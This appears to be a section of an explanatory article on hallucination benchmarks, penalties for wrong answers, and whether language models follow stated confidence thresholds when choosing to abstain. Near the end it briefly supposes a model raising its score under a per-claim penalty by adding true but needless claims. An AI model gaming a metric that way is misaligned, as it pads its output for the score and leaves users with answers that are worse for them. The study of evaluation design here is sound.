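Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), published in October, leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the two versions are not directly comparable. Even without the easy questions, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores on the public and private questions are almost the same, so there is little sign that models have benefited from seeing the public ones in training.

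Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 means it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher when wrong answers aren't penalized, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when each wrong answer loses 1 point. They would tie at a penalty of about 0.5 points.

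Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate can come from frequent abstention as well as from knowledge.

The instructions for AA-Omniscience tell models to be cautious, but not how cautious. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. If a model follows the instructions by answering only above 90% confidence, it will abstain on questions where answering would have raised its expected score. The test is therefore only partly an open rubric of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose.

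### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating a penalty for wrong answers helps only if it changes when models choose to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models answered almost every question at every penalty, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

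The same models often stated confidences low enough to justify abstaining. Wang and colleagues therefore had a program decide whether to answer by applying the right threshold to the stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in the comparison improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work properly.

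Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguishes being willing to abstain from following the threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When an extra line told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

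Abstention rose from 20% to 91% only because the models were offered a set phrase, though an evaluator might conclude that they had begun to follow the rule. Without the extra line offering that phrase, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions.

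Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain why models guess. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

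Larger models seem to respond better to stated thresholds. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, as did Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. The experiments also differ in their questions and wording, so model size may not be the only reason for the different results.

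Stating penalties in tests may still be worthwhile despite these results. Kalai and colleagues want such tests partly to measure whether a model adjusts to the penalty, and a model that doesn't adjust will score low when penalties are high. But Moon's results show that the abstention rate is a poor measure of this adjustment. Evaluators also need to report whether each model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers.

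Better incentives may not be enough to produce models that follow any stated threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with two thresholds, and it did not respond consistently to others. When trained on four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it was trained on. Moon also cites earlier work in which separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model. A company that knows what errors cost in its service may therefore find it easier to train for that one penalty.

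With an external threshold, a system never answers more often as the threshold rises, but its confidence scores still have to suit the questions. In Moon's tests, an external threshold on P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, did clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 50% when the labelled examples came from the same questions. It did worse than that line at 75% when the labels came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA.

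### Unstated stakes and hedged answers

People who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told about the penalty and 0.05 when it wasn't, and a user who just asks a question gets the second behaviour. A good score on a test with stated penalties could therefore make a model look more reliable than it is in ordinary use.

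Without a stated threshold, a model has to judge from the question how much harm an error would do. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for is usually harmless, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry is not. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could hide the penalty and vary it with the subject, to measure whether models recognise which errors are more serious. Evaluators would then have to agree on how serious each error is, which stating the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

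The other main objection is that real answers don't fall neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". If Maria Lund took her doctorate in 1932, "probably 1931" is wrong, but it does less harm than "certainly 1931". OpenAI's preprint calls the three categories a "false trichotomy" but defends them as an improvement on just right and wrong. It also mentions the opposite problem, that exact probabilities can sound absurd, such as when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

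AA-Omniscience has a category for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, which might include "in the 1930s" as the date of Lund's doctorate. Like an abstention, such an answer adds nothing to the net score. A developer training a model to maximise that score would have no reason to teach it to give the decade when it is unsure of the year, even though most readers would prefer the decade to no answer.

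Long texts fit the theorem even less well. It counts a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date is treated the same as one that is entirely invented. The preprint from OpenAI notes that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination instead. A penalty for each false claim would do this, but the model could then raise its score by adding true claims that nobody needs.
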